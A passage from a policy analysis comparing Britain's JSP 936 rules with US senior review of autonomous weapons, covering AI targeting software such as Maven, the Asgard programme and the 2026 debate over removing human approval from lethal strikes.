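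Then the maker retrains the program to find missile launchers. The testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new, because a learned program can get worse at recognising radars while it learns to recognise launchers. A new type of target is surely a material change, so the team should repeat the risk assessment. It must also re-examine how people control the munition in its new use. If the risk rating rises, the decision moves to more senior officials.

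### Two triggers for scrutiny

| | Britain, under JSP 936 | United States, under senior review |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Any AI in scope needs a risk assessment, and the rating sets the level of approval | The weapon is autonomous and fits no exemption |
| Who approves the munition | Anyone from the Army to a minister, depending on the rating | Three top officials before formal development, and three before fielding |
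| Software that only recommends targets | Covered | Not covered |
| After an update | Tests of old and new behaviour, and a new assessment if the risk may have changed | A new review if the weapon substantially differs from the one approved |
| If a project can't comply | The team adapts the requirements, and must assess and manage the added risk | The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need |

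The American procedure is stricter for this munition, because top Pentagon officials must review it twice, however safe its developers believe it is. In Britain, the developers' assessment helps determine how senior the approver is. An American waiver is also a single decision that the Pentagon must report to Congress, while British teams can adapt requirements in many small ways that nobody outside the ministry would notice.

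Britain has better rules than the United States for software like Maven. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 covers object recognition in surveillance and tools that propose courses of action. It also covers language models and reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's testing manual leaves out. A British program that drafted target lists would need a risk rating, a responsible senior officer and test evidence. If it replaced analysts or worked beside them, the team would also have to consider whether the analysts' standard of performance should still apply. Maven scored well below human analysts in figures published in 2024, so its team might have found that question difficult.

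The rules most relevant to a mistake like the one at Minab are weaker, because JSP 936 words them as "should", which is recommended practice, rather than "must", which is compulsory. When software advises an operator, the team *should* identify alternative sources of information. When it supports a risky decision, an expert *should* make additional checks on its output. A British headquarters could therefore approve a target based only on the software's output without breaking either rule. The ministry could make both rules compulsory for software that recommends targets, without burdening software that plans spare-parts deliveries.

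### How far the ministry has got

In its cover note to JSP 936, the ministry calls the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency had started early. They also record a warning that responsible AI "is not free" and needs money for training and technical assurance.

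By 2025 every major organisation in the ministry had appointed its Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the officers' own report, covered in UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. This is real progress, but it shows only that the posts are filled. The number of projects the officers have stopped or sent back for more testing would be better evidence. The ministry's AI centre has also published a handbook on applying JSP 936, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects from suppliers. Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, reviewed the requirements of JSP 936 and still found practical difficulties in applying them.

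Staff must label any document that AI helped to produce, but this rule has already proved hard to check from outside. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, from a freedom-of-information request, that the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. Staff could still be labelling every document, but the ministry would struggle to show that they are.

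The ministry is buying the kind of software that will show how well these rules work. In January 2026 it named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software over four years for Asgard, a programme to help British forces find and strike targets faster and at greater distances. Computer Weekly reports that Asgard has more than £1 billion in funding. A related project, the Digital Targeting Web, is meant to connect sensors and decision-makers to weapons across all the services. Its first elements were due in 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office.

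One of the targeting web's principles is that assurance, legalities, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". According to UK Defence Journal, a report based on interviews with British policymakers, practitioners and industry experts objects that safeguards by their nature slow processes down. The objection is right about any check that can end in a refusal, such as legal review, which has no purpose if lawyers may never delay a strike. Other safeguards, such as audit trails, take almost no time. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) tells companies to "assume automation; prove trust" and to build in audit trails that nobody can alter. After a mistaken strike, investigators could use such a trail to find out what the software displayed and who saw it.

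Action on Armed Violence, a British campaign group, remains concerned about secrecy, weak safeguards and the ministry's reliance on private contractors (Overton, 2026, *Britain's military AI revolution*).

### Will Britain let AI choose targets?

Around 1 June 2026 the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that defence ministers were re-examining whether humans must always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the paper that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must also be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. Carns said this was consistent with government policy: "We have strict rules and regulations, we'll stick to them."

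The Financial Times reported two proposals. Carns made his on the record, and it is largely consistent with the 2022 policy, under which limits set in advance already count as a form of human involvement. He pointed out that some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them. The other proposal comes from unnamed officials, who reportedly want human involvement to be optional. That would contradict the policy, which requires some form of human involvement in every weapon that selects and attacks targets. The article cites no draft text that would make this change.

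The 2022 policy does not require humans to always choose targets, although Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described officials as considering lifting such requirements. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, but warned that removing them could put significant pressure on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

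That May, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. The Latvian military discussed a theory that jamming had confused the drones, which then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If so, the jamming that makes autonomy attractive also helped to cause the mistake. But poor navigation could also explain the accident.

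Over the summer, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting became defence secretary (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). Cole and Wilkinson write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that the new government soon "doubled down" on its ambitions for military AI. It has kept the official language on safeguards. In October a Foreign Office minister told MPs that Britain promotes the "safe, legal and ethical" use of military AI (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

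UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that, after the UN conference in November, the defence minister Luke Pollard said weapons that detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement, and people must remain responsible for decisions to use force. Britain had previously considered existing law sufficient, but had also joined the consensus on preparing an international instrument.

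The stated policy is therefore the same as before the Financial Times report, but the rules that implement it may change. In February 2026 the government began a review of how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous military systems, and JSP 936 was due for its two-yearly review by November. Officials could also loosen the practice without rewriting the policy or the rules, by accepting ever larger search areas and longer flights as "context-appropriate".
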